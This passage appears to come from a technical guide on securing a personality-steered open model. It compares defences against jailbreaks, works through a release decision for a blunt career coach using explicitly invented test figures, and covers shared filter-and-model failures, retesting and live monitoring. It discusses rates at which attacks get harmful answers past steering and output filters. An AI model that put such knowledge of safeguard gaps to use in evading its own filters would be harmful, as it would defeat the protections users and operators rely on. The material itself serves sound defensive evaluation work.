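| Vector repaired by constrained ablation | 12.5% → 2.3% (measured) | At most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate on XSTest (measured) | 113% of the effect kept (measured) | None (inferred) |
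| Repaired vector and output classifier | 12.5% → 0.1–0.4% (inferred) | No data | As for the repaired vector, in answers that pass (inferred) | 0.13 seconds per answer (inferred) |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the starting rates come from different vectors, attacks and judges. None of the measured results comes from a Big Five persona. Circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers, represent trained defences here because Tran and colleagues tested them alongside other defences on four models.

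The estimate for the combination assumes that the classifier catches the same share of harmful answers after the repair. It could catch a smaller share, because the harmful answers that remain may be less obvious.

There is some direct evidence that a check which acts only on harmful prompts can avoid adding false refusals. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector fired on none of 100 harmless but provocative prompts for each of two models, so their false refusal rates stayed at 32% and 3%. With only 100 prompts, the detector's true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. The study did not use personality vectors.

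### A release decision

Suppose a company wants to host a blunt career coach on an 8B open model. Before testing, it sets four limits:

- At most 2% of attacks may produce a harmful answer that reaches the user.
- The service may block at most 0.3% of ordinary harmless answers.
- The false refusal rate on borderline prompts may be at most 3 points above that of the unsteered model with the same filter.
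- The coach must keep at least 80% of the original change in trait score.

The first two limits apply to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, not just the measured rate. The company attacks each complete version with 1,000 different harmful requests and collects its answers to 10,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 borderline ones. The results below are invented, and the upper end of each interval is in brackets.

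| Version | Harmful answers delivered | Ordinary answers blocked | Change in borderline refusals | Trait effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personality, with filter | 0.5% (1.2%) | 0.12% (0.21%) | Reference | None |
| Original vector, with filter | 3.1% (4.4%) | 0.15% (0.25%) | −2 points | 100% |
| Original vector, with stricter filter | 1.0% (1.8%) | 0.60% (0.77%) | +6 points | 100% |
| Repaired vector, with filter | 0.9% (1.7%) | 0.18% (0.28%) | +1 point | 88% |
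| Repaired vector, filter and conditional steering | 0.7% (1.4%) | 0.18% (0.28%) | +1 point | 86% |

With the original vector, the normal filter lets through too many harmful answers and the stricter one blocks too many harmless answers. Both versions with the repaired vector pass. Conditional steering seems to help slightly, with 7 harmful answers in 1,000 rather than 9, but these rates are too close to tell apart. It also switches off the coach's voice in some harmless replies. The company should choose the simpler version, with the repaired vector and the filter.

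The company should then look for failures that the two layers share by recording, for every answer, the filter's verdict and whether the repaired model refused. Suppose the repaired model gives 60 harmful answers in the 1,000 attacks, and the filter misses nine of them. A filter with 96% recall should miss only two or three, but its recall on these answers is 85%. The company should read all nine. If most involve manipulative advice, the filter needs more training examples of that kind.

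The 0.9% already includes these shared failures, because the company attacked the whole system. Multiplying the separate miss rates would have given about 0.24% and made the service look nearly four times safer than it was. If attackers had targeted only the filter or only the model, the test could have missed prompts that defeat both.

### When to test again

The company should repeat the full test when it changes the model's weights, the personality vector or its strength, the system prompt, or the filter or its threshold. It should also test each new blend of traits and each new language. A smaller run is enough after changes to batching or hardware, unless the results shift by more than they do between repeat runs. When a new kind of jailbreak appears, the company can rerun the attacks without repeating the tests on harmless prompts.

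Some changes come from users, so the company also has to monitor live traffic. At a false refusal rate of 0.18%, it should expect about 1,800 wrongly blocked answers per million, give or take about 80 by chance. It can estimate the number each week by having people label a random sample of blocked answers. A rise to 2,500 would be much larger than chance would explain, and might mean that users have started asking the coach about redundancy, workplace harassment or other subjects that the ordinary test prompts rarely covered. The company should add harmless prompts on those subjects and test again before it adjusts the threshold. If a confirmed harmful answer gets past both layers, the company should run a new round of attacks based on that request, even if the share of blocked answers has not changed.
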